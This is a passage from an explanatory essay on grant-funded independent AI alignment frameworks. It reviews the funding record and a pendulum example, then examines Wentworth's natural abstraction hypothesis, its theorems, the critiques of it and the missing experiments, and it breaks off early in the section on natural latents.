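# How far grant-funded independent alignment frameworks have been formalized and tested

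## Grant-funded frameworks and what makes a claim checkable

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals match what people want from them. Many alignment researchers work at companies and universities, but independent researchers developed several of the field's well-known frameworks, which are connected sets of concepts and claims about how AI systems think or come to have goals. Here, an independent researcher is someone who lives on grants made to them personally or to a very small team, and who holds no university or company post for the work. These researchers published mostly on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

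Five bodies of work fit that description at least in part: natural abstractions, natural latents, infra-Bayesianism, shard theory and brain-like AGI safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) All five include large claims, but they vary widely in how much has been stated precisely and how much has been tested.

### Who pays, and on what terms

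The fullest public record of such grants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund started in 2017 that gives much of its money to work on risks from AI. Its managers publish reports that name recipients and amounts and often include the managers' own doubts. The *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million, made in the sixteen months to that date. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications.

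Fund managers commonly offer a grantee about 70% of what they estimate that person would earn in industry. The fund generally expects full-time work in return and doesn't provide health insurance, an office or operations support. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated several of the grants below, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover such costs.

The managers were mostly backing a person's judgement. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated an early grant to John Wentworth, argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that researchers with a good record deserve "a sort of tenure", so that they can follow ideas that excite them even if nobody else is excited. Wentworth's application did excite others, and four of the six managers gave it the highest possible score. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, Habryka called Vanessa Kosoy's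 grant the one he was most excited about in that round, but admitted that he did not fully understand her research agenda and had relied on references from other researchers. When he recommended a second $100,000 in 2023, he still had not found anyone who could explain the work to him relatively straightforwardly. Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of Alexander Turner's research, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight than he expected from that direction.

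This is a defensible way to fund speculative work, but it means that a grant is weak evidence that anyone has checked a proof or a prediction. The grant amounts below therefore don't measure how well a framework has held up.

Of the two remaining reports, the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) includes a grant to Wentworth that the fund passed to a private donor, and *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers the eleven months to March 2024. The table lists the grants most directly relevant to the five frameworks.

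| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose and term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Nov 2020 | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment | Long-Term Future Fund |
| John Wentworth | Apr 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Long-Term Future Fund |
| John Wentworth | Dec 2021 | $50,000 | Alignment research (private donor) | Long-Term Future Fund |
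| John Wentworth | Sep 2022 | $180,000 | One year on applications of natural abstraction | Bergal and colleagues |
| Gunnar Zarncke | Sep 2022 | $16,600 | One year on human social instincts, implementing Steven Byrnes's ideas | Bergal and colleagues |
| David Udell | Oct 2022 | $100,000 | One year of distillation and conceptual research with Turner's group, Team Shard | Bergal and colleagues |
| Alexander Turner and team | Mar 2023 | $115,411 | Understanding and changing the motivations inside a trained network | Bergal and colleagues |
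| Alexander Turner | Apr 2023 | $220,000 | One year on shard theory and on interpreting trained agents (approved, not yet paid when reported) | Bergal and colleagues |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Apr 2023 | $100,000 | Half of her stipend for two years | Bergal and colleagues |
| John Wentworth | Jan 2024 | $200,000 | One year on natural abstractions, with products as a source of feedback | Zhang and colleagues |

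Wentworth, the best-funded person on the list, received four grants totaling $465,000 over about three years from the fund and one private donor. The fund spent roughly that much every two weeks in the spring of 2023, when it was spending about $1 million a month.

Smaller sums went to people around the main authors. Logan Smith got $40,000 for six months on shard theory, and Viktoria Malyasova got $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before a mentoring program. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a separate funder, supported Paul Rapoport's independent work on infra-Bayesian agents in population games. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid got $40,000 solely to turn finished forum posts on steering language models into a conference paper. The managers wanted academics to read and criticize the work.

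Much of this arrangement is ending. Zhang and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 19.3% for the eleven months to March 2024, about half the earlier figure, after available funding fell. The fund has since decided to close. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers writes that it had few peers in AI safety when it began, but that other grantmakers have since set up large programs and billions of dollars from AI company employees may follow. EA Funds, the fund's parent, is launching a Transformative AI Fund to replace it. EA Funds promises fast, early-stage grants and a tolerance for failure, and is concerned that the field has too few organizations for the philanthropy it expects.

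The British government now also funds alignment research. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and has since announced its first 60 awards and a total of £27 million. On Manifund, a platform where individuals choose grants on behalf of donors, prominent grants from 2025 and 2026 range from $5,000 to $100,000, and many go to organizations. Money for alignment is therefore not scarce in general, but it is less clear whether anyone will keep funding a single theorist for a year at a time.

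### The five frameworks and how independent each was

The only criterion for including these five frameworks was that grants to named individuals paid for at least part of their development. The criterion is deliberately loose, because excluding all work with institutional ties would leave little besides Wentworth's.

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds, human and artificial, come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. If it holds, a trained network's internal concept of a tree should resemble ours closely enough for us to find and use it. Hubinger's write-up describes Wentworth as an independent researcher, and his is the clearest of the five cases.

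Wentworth and David Lorell developed *natural latents* as the mathematical successor to that hypothesis. The theory concerns hidden quantities that explain what an observer sees, and its theorems give conditions under which two observers' hidden quantities must correspond. Wentworth's January 2024 stipend was for the same line of research, so this work is independent in the same sense as the earlier work.

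*Infra-Bayesianism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and decision in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges each option by the worst case in the set. It is intended for a world too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to describe in full. Kosoy was only partly independent under the 2023 grant, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, paid half of her stipend.

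Turner and Quintin Pope proposed *shard theory* in 2022. On their account, training builds up many separate learned influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in certain contexts, and an agent's values consist of these shards rather than one overall goal. Both men had substantial university ties. Pope was a doctoral student, and in 2022 the fund was topping up Turner's pay as a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group. The grantmakers call Turner an independent researcher on the ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* page, which lists the $220,000 stipend. He later joined Google DeepMind.

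*Brain-like AGI safety* is Steven Byrnes's attempt to work out what would go wrong, and what might help, if engineers built AGI on principles like those of the human brain. It relies on dividing the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that supply innate drives. This framework fits the rule least well, because the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* page lists him as a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute, a philanthropic research organization, and Bergal and colleagues list no grant to him by name. It qualifies through Zarncke's $16,600 grant. Byrnes's position also carries an unusual publishing condition, because Astera refuses to spend staff time or money on journal publications and wants research released openly instead. McCaleb and Chou write in *Program Update* that Astera is refocusing its residency program on people and ideas where it has a long-term commitment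 and in-house expertise.

### Six questions, tried on a pendulum

Formalizing a claim means restating it in defined terms so that someone can prove or refute it. A claim is testable if some possible observation, named in advance, would count against it. A claim can be formalized without being testable, as a case from physics shows. People often confuse the two because they assume a mathematical theory must be closer to the facts than a verbal one.

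Galileo held that a pendulum takes the same time over every swing, wide or narrow. Six questions show how well that claim stands up.

1. *Are the central terms defined?* A definition fixes what a word covers, so that two people cannot mean different things by it and both claim to be right. Here the period is the time for one full swing out and back, the width is the angle of release, and an ideal pendulum is a point-like weight on a rigid, weightless rod without friction. All the terms pass.

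2. *Is anything proved?* A theorem is a statement that follows from listed assumptions by steps that anyone can check. Suppose that the force pulling the weight back grows in exact proportion to the angle. Then the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The width does not appear in the formula, so every swing takes the same time.

3. *Do the theorems support the headline claim?* Only in part. On a real pendulum the force grows with the sine of the angle, which lags behind the angle itself as the swing widens. What helps here is an approximation bound, a proved limit on how far the truth can stray from the simple result when the assumptions hold only roughly. For releases of up to 20 degrees the true period exceeds the formula by less than 1%. At 80 degrees the gap is about 14%. The mathematics therefore supports "narrow swings take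 nearly the same time", which is a weaker claim than Galileo's.

4. *Can the quantities be measured?* Yes, with a ruler, a protractor and a clock. That is easy to take for granted, and plenty of well-defined quantities have no instrument that reads them.

5. *Was a prediction stated that could fail?* Galileo stated one. Two people who count the swings of equal pendulums, one wide and one narrow, should still agree after hundreds of swings. This is a falsifiable prediction, because it names a result (the counts drift apart) that would show the claim to be wrong.

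6. *Has an outsider checked the work?* In the 1630s Marin Mersenne, a French scholar with no stake in the answer, found that wide swings take longer. Later Christiaan Huygens proved, in work he published in 1673, that the period is exactly constant if the weight follows a different curve, the cycloid, instead of a circle.

Mersenne refuted Galileo's claim without a theorem. Galileo had stated it in ordinary words, clearly enough that testing it took only two strings and some patience. A loose claim can therefore be testable, provided it is not so loose that its author can explain away any outcome.

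The theorem in the second answer, by contrast, is true, and no experiment could count against it, because it describes an ideal pendulum that does not exist. To get a prediction from it, someone has to add the claim that real pendulums behave enough like the ideal one. Only that added claim could be wrong about the world, and it is easy to leave unstated. A theorem about idealized learners or observers likewise gives no testable prediction until someone says which trained network it describes, and how closely.

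Formalization still matters. Mersenne could report that a pendulum's wide swings take longer, but the full equation predicts how much longer at each angle, which is a much harder test to pass. Precise definitions also make it harder to explain away a failed test. If nobody has defined "concept", a researcher who searches a network for a particular concept and finds nothing can always say they looked in the wrong place.

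A claim can still be useful when the answer to one of the questions is bad. Galileo claimed that a pendulum's swing takes the same time however wide it is. This is false for wide swings but nearly true for narrow ones, which clockmakers used to build good clocks.

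## Natural abstractions: an empirical hypothesis and its missing experiments

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the physical world, and Wentworth said from the start that experiments would have to settle it. His simplest example is a box of gas. Tracking every molecule won't tell you what the gas will do later, because each collision magnifies the errors in your measurements until the individual positions and speeds are useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. Wentworth argues that an alien or a neural network trying to predict the gas would arrive at the same three numbers, because chaos wipes out all the other information.

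The hypothesis extends this idea to trees, cars and other people. An *abstraction* here is a summary of a complicated system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. Abstractions matter for alignment because people use them to describe what they want. Nobody has preferences about the positions of the atoms in a forest, so an AI system with no concept of a tree would be hard to instruct about forests.

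When Wentworth announced the project in April 2021, he divided the hypothesis into three parts. Two were empirical claims that small summaries of physical systems are enough to predict distant events and that these summaries match the concepts people use. The third was that a wide variety of minds converge on the same summaries. He hoped for theorems about this third part and planned to use experiments to find out which theorems to look for.

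He planned a kind of experiment for each part. The first two would simulate something realistic in detail, compute which information matters far away, and check whether there is only a small amount of it and whether a person would recognize it. The third would train networks in simulated worlds with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the networks. He eventually wanted an algorithm that could take in any environment and list its abstractions. But calculating directly which information matters far away took far too much computation, because it meant averaging over all the possible values of a vast number of noisy variables. So he started with theory, which was supposed to make the experiments feasible.

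### Nine claims under one name

In March 2023 three other researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, published a long examination of the results. Beforehand, they had met Wentworth to check their understanding and shown him a draft. Much of his mathematics was informal and scattered across many posts, and they worried that readers could not tell theorems from conjectures.

Their main contribution was to separate two ideas that people had been treating as one. The *universality hypothesis* is that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is a proposal about what those abstractions are mathematically. Either could be true without the other. They count nine claims in all, including a background claim about the universe. The last column of the table gives the kind of evidence that could settle each claim.

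| Claim | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe abstracts well: small summaries of large systems exist and work | Empirical |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn parts of one fairly small set of abstractions | Empirical, perhaps with theorems about training |
| 1b | That set is roughly discrete, so its members don't shade into one another | Empirical |
| 1c | General-purpose systems can learn all of the set | Empirical, perhaps with theorems about training |
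| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use these abstractions | Empirical |
| 2a | Natural abstractions depend only on information that is present in many places at once | Mixed |
| 2b | Resampling or minimal latent variables can define that information exactly | Mathematical |
| 2c | Most information in our universe is not present in many places | Empirical |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | Empirical |

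The hypothesis depends on claim 1b, that useful abstractions are separate items rather than points on a continuum. A rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, and one could invent endless mixtures of the two, such as the speed squared times the temperature. If different minds used different mixtures, each would have a workable concept, but no two concepts would match.

The word "most" in 1a is also loose. Wentworth's best guess at the relevant class, at the time, was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, which was meant to include evolved brains and trained networks. A reader of the 2023 examination complained that "most" made the claim hard to refute, since anyone who found two minds without a shared concept could be told that the hypothesis only covers most minds.

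Only claim 2b is purely mathematical, and nearly all of Wentworth's formal work addresses it. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in this claim than in most of the others.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth first defined an abstraction as the information about a system that still matters far away from it. He published his main result about such information in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the children's game in which players pass a whispered message down a line.

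The original message is M₀, and the later ones are M₁, M₂ and so on. They form a Markov chain, meaning each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. fₙ(Mₙ) is P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities that a listener at step n should give to each possible original. The theorem has two parts. First, fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information that Mₙ has about M₀. Second, these probabilities converge as n grows, so far along the line, each listener's probabilities are almost the same as the next's.

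The first part is close to a definition. The second takes four steps.

1. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much the nth message reveals about the original. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so this quantity never rises.
2. It also cannot fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must level off.
3. The information lost between step n and a later step n+k equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which is what the earlier message could still teach someone who already has the later one.
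4. Far along the line that loss is close to zero. The earlier message then adds almost nothing to the later one, so both give nearly the same probabilities for M₀.

To apply this to physics, Wentworth replaces the players with nested boundaries around an object. Each boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that carries all the influence between what is inside it and what is outside. For example, whatever a distant instrument can learn about a hot toaster's temperature has to pass through every layer of air around the toaster.

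His slogan for the result is that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost. He also calls what survives a "deterministic constraint", a quantity that is equal from one layer to the next. Both phrases are easy to take too literally, as his own example shows. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and repeats. If each cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm, no string ever matches its parent exactly, but the errors partly cancel in the average length of a layer. The typical error in that average, compared with the original string, is about 0.71 mm after one round and 0.87 mm after two, and it never exceeds 1 mm. Approximate information about the first string's length therefore lasts forever, although at no finite stage is anything passed on exactly.

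The theorem is correct but weaker than its name and examples suggest. In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, one reader gave what they called an "uncharitable summary", that the first half is a tautology and the second means only that you cannot keep losing information forever. The same reader pointed out that Wentworth's proof assumed the information becomes exactly constant at some point, which need not happen in real systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner's version covers gradual convergence as well.

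More seriously, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the surviving summary is small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still applies and the "summary" is the entire message. Wentworth had nevertheless sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a few numbers, which are the subject of claim 0.

### Resampling and minimal latent variables

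The first definition is awkward because the abstraction depends on which boundaries someone draws. Wentworth's second definition avoids this by using the number of places that hold the same information.

Wentworth defines the redundant information in a set of variables as whatever remains after endlessly resampling them, one at a time, each given the current values of the others. In symbols, this is I(X⁰; X^∞), the mutual information between the starting values and the final ones. The process is nearly the same as Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics. For example, suppose a thousand thermometers hang in one room, each with its own small error. If we repeatedly pick one at random and replace its reading with a random one that is plausible given the other 999, the original errors are gone after a few passes through the room. The average reading has barely moved, because it could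 always be restored from the other thermometers.

With finitely many noisy thermometers, each resampled reading adds a small error, so the average slowly drifts and endless resampling eventually erases all information, including the temperature. The definition gives the intended answer only with infinitely many variables or with copies that match exactly.

Another problem is that if a system contains every variable exactly twice, all its information counts as redundant, including details that nobody would call an abstraction. The natural fix is to resample several variables at once, so that only widely copied information survives, but this requires choosing how many variables to resample.

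Wentworth argued that the redundant information includes every summary from the first definition, whatever boundaries one draws. He reasoned that resampling a single variable changes at most one of the nested boundaries, so the summary in the limit stays the same. Chan, Lang and Jenner found this argument plausible but did not turn it into a proof, and they weren't sure that anyone could. It was not even clear in what sense the resampled values converge.

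The third definition uses a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in a model that explains the observed ones. In the thermometer example, it is the true temperature. Once you know it, one instrument's reading doesn't help you predict another's, because their errors are independent. Wentworth proposed that a natural abstraction is the minimal latent variable that makes all the observed variables independent of one another once its value is known. Minimal means that any information it contains about them is also contained in every other latent variable that makes them independent.

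A short argument suggests that this third definition also stays within the redundant information. Once all the readings except one are known, only the remaining reading is uncertain, so the readings are trivially independent given those 999. The minimal latent variable can therefore contain nothing about the readings that those 999 lack. The same holds whichever thermometer one leaves out, so resampling one instrument cannot destroy the latent variable. This argument is also only an outline, and it assumes that a minimal latent variable exists, which nobody had shown for a reasonably broad class of systems.

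The three plausible definitions seemed to describe the same thing, which is mildly encouraging. Wentworth later moved on to natural latents, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines by adding an explicit redundancy requirement to the third definition.

### The proof that failed

Even with a small abstraction in hand, describing the remaining details could be very complicated. Wentworth hoped to show that it usually isn't. He began from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics about when a short summary can replace a large body of data. Suppose that a few numbers, G(X), contain everything the data X reveal about some unknown parameters Θ, and that they still suffice as the data grow. Under certain conditions, the data must then follow a distribution of the form

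P(X | Θ) = h(X) · exp(U(Θ) · G(X)) / Z(Θ),

where U and h are functions and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call distributions of this form the exponential family. It includes the normal distribution and is unusually easy to compute with.

The classical theorem assumes independent data points. Wentworth generalized it to variables that influence one another, provided each interacts directly with only a few neighbors. The exponential form then holds for all but a limited number of variables. He then tried to connect this result to redundant information, which would have shown that, given the abstraction, the low-level details follow a maximum-entropy distribution, meaning one as random as the abstraction allows. He mentioned a proof in his 2022 update, but by the time Chan, Lang and Jenner asked about it, he had found the proof was wrong, and he put the chance that the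 whole statement was false at 80%.

The state of the mathematics in March 2023 was therefore uneven.

| Result | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Detailed sketch by Wentworth, full proof by Chan |
| Generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem | Detailed sketch by Wentworth, formal proof by Lang with some technical conditions still to clarify |
| Redundant information includes all Telephone summaries | Sketch only |
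| Redundant information includes minimal latent variables | Informal argument only |
| Details follow a maximum-entropy distribution given the abstraction | Wentworth considered his proof wrong and the statement probably false |

Outsiders wrote full proofs of the two theorems about a year and a half after the sketches, an unusually close check for a forum project. Neither theorem establishes that different minds share concepts.

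### What the theorems leave out

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most concrete objection is that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. They illustrate it with two particles that always lie on the same side of zero. Suppose, for instance, that the pair is equally likely to be centered at +10 or −10, and that the second particle is, independently, 2 units to the right or left of the first. The possible positions are (9, 11), (11, 9), (−9, −11) and (−11, −9). Each particle's position determines the other's, so all the information is redundant, and resampling one position at a time changes nothing.

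We can also describe the same pair by its center of mass and the signed distance from the first particle to the second. Knowing that the center is at +10 doesn't help you work out which particle is on the left. Resampling scrambles both numbers, and no redundant information remains. Physicists routinely use both descriptions, so if natural abstractions are redundant information, whether this system has any depends on the choice of coordinates.

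Wentworth answered that physics favors some descriptions. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into patches of space and time, and a description that mixes distant patches is artificial. The choice of description within each patch then doesn't affect what the patches share. The objections were that a center of mass plus distances is a reasonable description of a large number of particles, and that many small local changes of description can add up to a global one. A physicist who works on the branches of the quantum wavefunction reported a similar problem there, which several researchers in that field also handle by appealing to spatial locality. Wentworth's answer is respectable, but in 2023 it was an intuition about physics that none of his theorems included.

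Another gap is that the theorems describe infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing next to the machine but is noise to an observer in another galaxy, so the limit of infinite distance, taken literally, discards the gear along with nearly everything else that people have words for. Wentworth agreed completely. He had kept his proofs as sketches partly because he did not yet know the right way to handle finite systems, which he said had turned out harder than he expected. His later post *Natural Latents: The Math* describes good handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously".

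Wentworth also accepted the objection about encoding. Information theory measures what someone could work out with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers build functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the output of such a function can contain all the information in the input while being useless for recovering it. Two minds could therefore hold the same information about trees with no feasible way to translate one's concept into the other's. The hypothesis is attractive for alignment because it would make translation easy, so this problem matters more than the infinite limits. Wentworth said he had spent the previous month mainly on it.

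The remaining criticism was that the theorems don't support the headline claims. None of them shows that trained systems learn redundant information, that the set of useful abstractions is discrete, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had described the last claim as basically proven, but now conceded that he had been a bit overexcited. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that there would be few deterministic constraints, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

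One reader also noted that the theory does not cover learning. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, someone should work out which abstractions a mind can learn from a given amount of data and computing power. Another reader asked about numbers. Few concepts seem more natural than "three", but no single one of three objects on a floor reveals how many there are, so "three" does not look redundant in the way a gear's rotation does.

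Nate Soares of MIRI published a separate review twelve days after Chan, Lang and Jenner published theirs. He was sympathetic, having pursued a similar idea some years earlier, and he had questioned Wentworth at length. He examined a theorem about resampling which holds, roughly, that once you know everything that resampling preserves, variables far enough along an infinite list give you no further information about the system. Soares tried a counterexample in which the list repeated a single variable. Wentworth replied that the variables must all be distinct, and the theorem turned out to need infinitely many of them. Soares then built an infinite example in which the finite versions don't approach the infinite one. He asked what anyone could learn from such a theorem about the concept of a window, given that there are only finitely many windows.

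Soares objected that Wentworth's result works at infinity but implies nothing interesting about any finite case. This is the reverse of the situation in physics, where physicists often ignore mathematicians' worries about infinity because their equations work well in finite cases. The objection is more serious than a complaint about untidy proofs, because it implies that even a finished theorem would describe the wrong object.

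Soares also argued that the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes what most needs explaining. Wentworth had been thinking of Θ, the information that links distant parts of a system, as small. But the theorem requires G, the summary of what can be learned about Θ from observations, to be small, and a small Θ does not guarantee this. The theorem takes small summaries as given, but explaining why the world so often allows them is close to the original question. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had kept losing track of the distinction between Θ and G.

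Still, Soares was on balance enthusiastic about Wentworth's general direction and thought someone could probably repair the resampling theorem. But he doubted the larger picture. He expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind attends to would depend heavily on its architecture and training.

### The experiments

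Wentworth's $35,000 grant of April 2021 was for tools to test the hypothesis, and he planned to take stock after six months. His September 2021 update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, deals more with his research process than with results, though it points to some, including the Telephone theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner found that in April, September and December of that year he was optimistic about running experiments soon. By March 2023 there had been no major empirical test.

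Wentworth had run some small experiments. He and a collaborator, Jeffery Andrade, tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules, but Wentworth said this "basically did not work". He had more success calculating abstractions in a limited, local sense inside a network that generates images. In the summer of 2022 he also ran fairly simple checks, based on information at a distance, on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. As of early 2023 he had not published a write-up of either the Game of Life attempt or the image-network experiment. The efficient algorithms for simulated worlds that he had hoped to have by about mid-2022 had not materialized.

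Outsiders can learn very little from a success and a failure reported without methods or numbers. The failure is more informative, because the Game of Life is fully known and noise-free and would seem a good place to use a tool that identifies abstractions. But the failure could be due to a bad algorithm, a wrong definition, or the possibility that the Game of Life abstracts poorly.

Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed their own experiment, also on MNIST. They would first train a model that assigns a probability to every possible image. They would then train a second network to compress each image as much as possible while ensuring that the 784 pixels are independent of one another given the compressed version. The compressed version should approximate the minimal latent variable. If the theory is right, it should contain the digit's value and something about the handwriting, but little else.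 One could also resample an image of a six pixel by pixel for a long time. The theory predicts that it will remain a six in roughly the same style.

If the sixes turned into fours or into noise, the prediction would fail, and that would count against the redundancy definition. The proposal also lists its own weaknesses. The model of the images would be imperfect and would give high probability to some pictures that look nothing like digits. The calculation might require too much computation. And if the compressed version came out as an unreadable string of numbers, the encoding gap would make it hard to tell whether it contained no human concept or contained one in an unfamiliar code. Wentworth said he loved these ideas, but his priority was getting to the right theory quickly, and he ran experiments only as far as they helped with that.

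The agenda remains small. *Natural abstractions*, a listing of the research area, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it. The recent outputs it lists are mostly theoretical and include Wentworth and Lorell's paper and Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of concepts.

### Do networks converge anyway?

Other researchers have compared networks for years without using Wentworth's definitions, and their evidence on the universality hypothesis is mixed.

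Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that several image-recognition networks with different designs, including AlexNet and two versions of Inception, had developed the same detectors for simple features such as curves. The detectors also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places rather than objects. The researchers called their evidence anecdotal. They also found individual neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

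Several studies, however, found differences between separately trained networks. A 2015 paper by Li and colleagues, one of the first to make such comparisons, found some features that appeared in one network and not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed in 2019 that separate training runs of the same language model, BERT, generalized differently on new tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, and found that networks with the same architecture learned different representations even when they saw the same data in the same order.

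In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made a bolder claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different media such as text and images, are moving toward one shared statistical model of reality. Their explanation, which resembles Wentworth's, is that all the data come from one world and better models capture more of it.

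A more modest explanation is that the networks agree because they were trained under similar conditions. They learned from photographs, captions and text that people made, using instruments people designed, about things people found interesting, and they share design features that favor simple solutions. Their agreement could reflect the human world rather than the structure of reality in general. Agreement on simple features is weak evidence in any case, because a curve detector is close to the mathematically best way to encode a small patch of an image. The hypothesis needs convergence on concepts like trees, for which Olah's comparisons offered much less support.

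The modest explanation might be good enough for alignment. If AI systems keep learning mainly from human data, people need those systems to share human concepts, and it matters less whether an alien would share them too. But this explanation would support claim 1d while leaving 1a open and Wentworth's mathematics untested. Comparing two networks shows whether they learned the same concepts. Testing the redundant information hypothesis also requires calculating which information in the environment is redundant, a step that has been missing since 2021, and checking whether that information is what the networks learned.

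### What would count against the hypothesis

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood asked when two systems with different abstractions would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, and found that he could explain away nearly every case. The work grew out of discussions on a fellowship that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for.

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can attribute some differences in concepts to different sensors or environments. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. For the harder cases, Harwood invented a game in which two players have the same sensors and environment and differ only in their goals. Each player moves a cursor around a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels and can flip the color of the pixel under it. The first player scores a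 point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it can store an instruction for every situation and needs no abstractions. If it must keep its program short, it will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second player, under the same memory limit, scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square, so it should develop the concepts "rim" and "center" instead.

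If a defender excludes all these cases, the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood observed that this is close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender replied in the comments and conceded much less than Harwood expected. The defender agreed that the systems' environments must be mostly the same, but said their senses, goals and constraints can differ. The more their senses differ, the more capable the systems must be. Humans, for example, cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but formed concepts of both once their science was good enough. If capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. Weaker or narrower systems should still each use part of the same discrete set of concepts, so finding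 a smooth continuum of concepts among them would also count against the hypothesis.

This answer makes the hypothesis testable in principle. Neither player in the pixel game needs general-purpose abilities, so the game is not a counterexample. Another commenter pointed out that if both players shared one board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn the other's concepts.

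The words "capable" and "general-purpose" make the hypothesis hard to test. If two large networks with different training goals have different concepts of a tree, a defender can say that one of them was not yet capable enough. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to fix a threshold of capability before looking inside the networks, and measure capability by something other than the concepts they use, such as their scores on a wide range of unrelated tasks. They would also need an agreed standard for when two concepts count as different. As a step in this direction, Harwood proposed, crediting a suggestion by Alex Altair, that small changes in a system's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in its abstractions should require enormously different goals. He had not found any work that made this precise.

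## Natural latents: precise theorems and a refuted proof

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell starts with two agents who make the same predictions about some part of the world, which avoids the question of which minds are capable enough to share concepts. The agents' models can still contain quite different hidden quantities, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent can be sure that a hidden quantity in its own model is a function of the hidden quantities in the other's.

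Wentworth and Lorell published an exact answer in September 2025, in a paper funded by the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their theorems need only two observed variables, whereas some earlier definitions worked properly only in infinite systems. They prove the theorems and bound the error when the conditions hold only approximately. A related theorem they had published the month before turned out to be false.

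### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a sealed box of gas has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart, and let Λ be the temperature.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

If one region is full of fast molecules, the other probably is too. But if you already know the temperature, the details of one region don't help you predict the other, because chaotic motion has destroyed any other correlation between them.

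*Redundancy* means that you can work out Λ from either region alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Each region contains enough molecules to give the temperature of the whole box. A *natural latent* is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions, so temperature is a natural latent over the two regions.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has examined one region. (An exact temperature has infinitely many decimal places, so Λ has to be a rounded one.) The mediation error is a KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

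D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / Q(x)].

Here P is the true distribution, and Q is the distribution that would hold if X₁ and X₂ were exactly independent given Λ. The mediation error then equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the two regions still share after you know the temperature. KL divergence is not symmetric, because it averages using P's probabilities, not Q's. An outcome that almost never happens under P adds almost nothing to the total, even if it is common under Q.

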